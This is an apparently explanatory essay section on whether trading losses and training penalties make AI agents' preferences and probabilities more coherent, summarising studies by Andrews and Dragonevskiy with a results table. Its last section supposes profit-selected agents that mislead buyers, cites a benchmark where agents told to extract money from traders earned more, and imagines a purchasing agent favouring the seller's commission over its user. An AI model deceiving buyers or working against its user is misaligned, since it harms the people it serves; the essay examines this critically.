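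Wealth can also flow away from accurate traders for several reasons, one of which is that they may reinvest less. In the example above, if the accurate agent's owner withdraws 4% of the agent's money after each bet and the other owner withdraws 1%, the accurate agent falls behind by about 1% a bet. In incomplete markets, optimistic traders can push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders sensibly save less, and their wealth then dwindles away.

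Blume and Easley's review notes that irrational traders can drive out perfectly rational ones whose investment rules don't make their wealth grow as fast as possible. Kogan, Ross and colleagues conclude that market selection works if traders' resources or their relative aversion to risk stay within bounds, but that this result can't be extended much beyond such cases.

These results also concern the accuracy of beliefs rather than their coherence. Suppose an agent gives the event a 61% chance and its opposite a 41% chance, for a total of 102%. If it divides its money in those proportions, it bets 59.8% on the event and steadily takes wealth from a coherent agent that gives the event a 50% chance. A bookmaker could still sell it a bet paying $1 on each outcome for a combined $1.02, but in the market its small incoherence harms it much less than inaccuracy harms the other agent.

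The biggest obstacle to trading losses making AI agents more coherent may be that the agents trade with other people's money. In Alchian's account, firms that lose money disappear because they run out of capital. But if an owner refills an agent's account each month, an agent with a preference cycle can lose money indefinitely without leaving the market.

### Training for coherence without an exploiter

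A developer can test a model for contradictions and penalize them during training. Andrews proposes doing this with invented choices, which need no correct answers or human ratings because the test only checks whether the model's answers contradict each other.

For probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book. For purchases, Andrews suggests an index of how far a buyer's budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears, and the penalty is 1 minus that index. In the earlier example with two kinds of chip, the agent spent $10 each day although the bundle it rejected cost $5. The contradiction disappears if a rejected bundle counts only when it costs less than half of what the agent spent, so the index is 0.5 and the penalty is also 0.5. A third test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain a model's investments.

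Andrews prefers this index to the money pump index because a tiny change in a purchase can make the money pump index jump, and a penalty that changes smoothly gives training a clearer direction. He would also count contradictions that arise when a trainer rewords a question or reorders its contents, so the same method could reduce framing effects. Andrews doesn't report any training experiments of his own.

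Dragonevskiy (2026) tested a similar idea in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. He argues that ordinary training can create contradictions that a larger model won't remove. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in another. The best predictor of the text gives the claim a 60% chance when a question is in the first style and a 40% chance when it is in the second. A bettor can use the second style to buy a $1 contract on the claim from the model at 40 cents, then use the first to sell it back at 60. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, but a user's wording isn't evidence that the claim is true.

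His training method adds a simulated bettor that looks for such contradictions, and penalizes the model by the amount the bettor would win. In a first experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this nearly eliminated contradictions between statements and their denials. But two of the four training runs went wrong. Some models became coherent by giving every claim a 50% chance, and others gave confident, consistent answers that were largely unrelated to the truth.

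Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers. The table compares the original model with ten training runs on facts alone and ten runs that also used both penalties. Profits are per $1 staked.

| Measure | Original model | Facts alone | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a statement and its denial (median) | 23.7¢ | 28.2¢ | 0.15¢ |
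| Profit from asking in different formats (average) | 9.7¢ | 11.6¢ | 4.1¢ |
| Profit from chains of comparisons, not penalized in training (average) | 0.36¢ | 2.0¢ | 0.15¢ |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs with both penalties met his standard for stability. In a separate test without the bettor, the accuracy penalty did not reduce contradictions between formats, so the bettor caused that improvement.

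The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts. The original version of that model was nearly certain about most claims, so its low incoherence scores partly reflected overconfidence. This single-author preprint covers only small models and tests probabilities rather than preferences between goods. It is still direct evidence that training can remove a contradiction before a real exploiter finds it.

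### Would coherence learned in markets spread?

The evidence is mixed on whether training for good results also makes a model more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its contradictions, although the training didn't target them. Profit in a prediction market would be a similar reward. But in Dragonevskiy's experiment, training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55% to 83% and made all three kinds of contradiction worse. A developer who retrained an agent to make better purchases could therefore make its other judgements less consistent.

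The effects of direct training have spread somewhat further. Performance on Dragonevskiy's chains of comparisons improved even though the simulated bettor never bet on them. However, those chains were fairly similar to the training material, since they used relations that also appeared there, such as "higher than". Andrews also cites Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to imitate correct Bayesian reasoning and found that the gains carried over to new tasks.

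None of these experiments tested whether consistent trading leads to consistent choices on other subjects, such as moral questions or a model's own future. Owners also have little commercial reason to seek that consistency, because contradictions on those subjects don't lose them money in trades.

Repairs made outside the model don't carry over to other tasks. If the owner adds software that stores a fixed ranking of computing blocks, the agent buys those blocks consistently, but the model's preferences don't change. Its choices may still be cyclic when the owner uses it to book travel.

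### What profit rewards

Owners who select agents for profit may end up with agents that are better at exploiting others. Suppose one agent loses $1.50 a week to a money pump but earns $20 by misleading buyers, while a coherent and honest agent earns $10. An owner who looks only at profit will keep the first agent, despite its cyclic preferences. In BazaarBench, agents earned more when their instructions told them to extract money from other traders.

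Selection for profit could still remove some cycles. An otherwise identical agent without the misleading agent's cycle would earn $1.50 more a week, so a careful owner will eventually choose it. The new agent would be more coherent, but it would still mislead buyers.

Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour, because a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs or goals. He notes that research showing more coherent preferences in larger models also found some unappealing preferences. Yudkowsky agrees that coherence doesn't determine what an agent should value. A purchasing agent that always ranks the seller's commission above its user's savings could have coherent preferences and still make its user overpay on every order.
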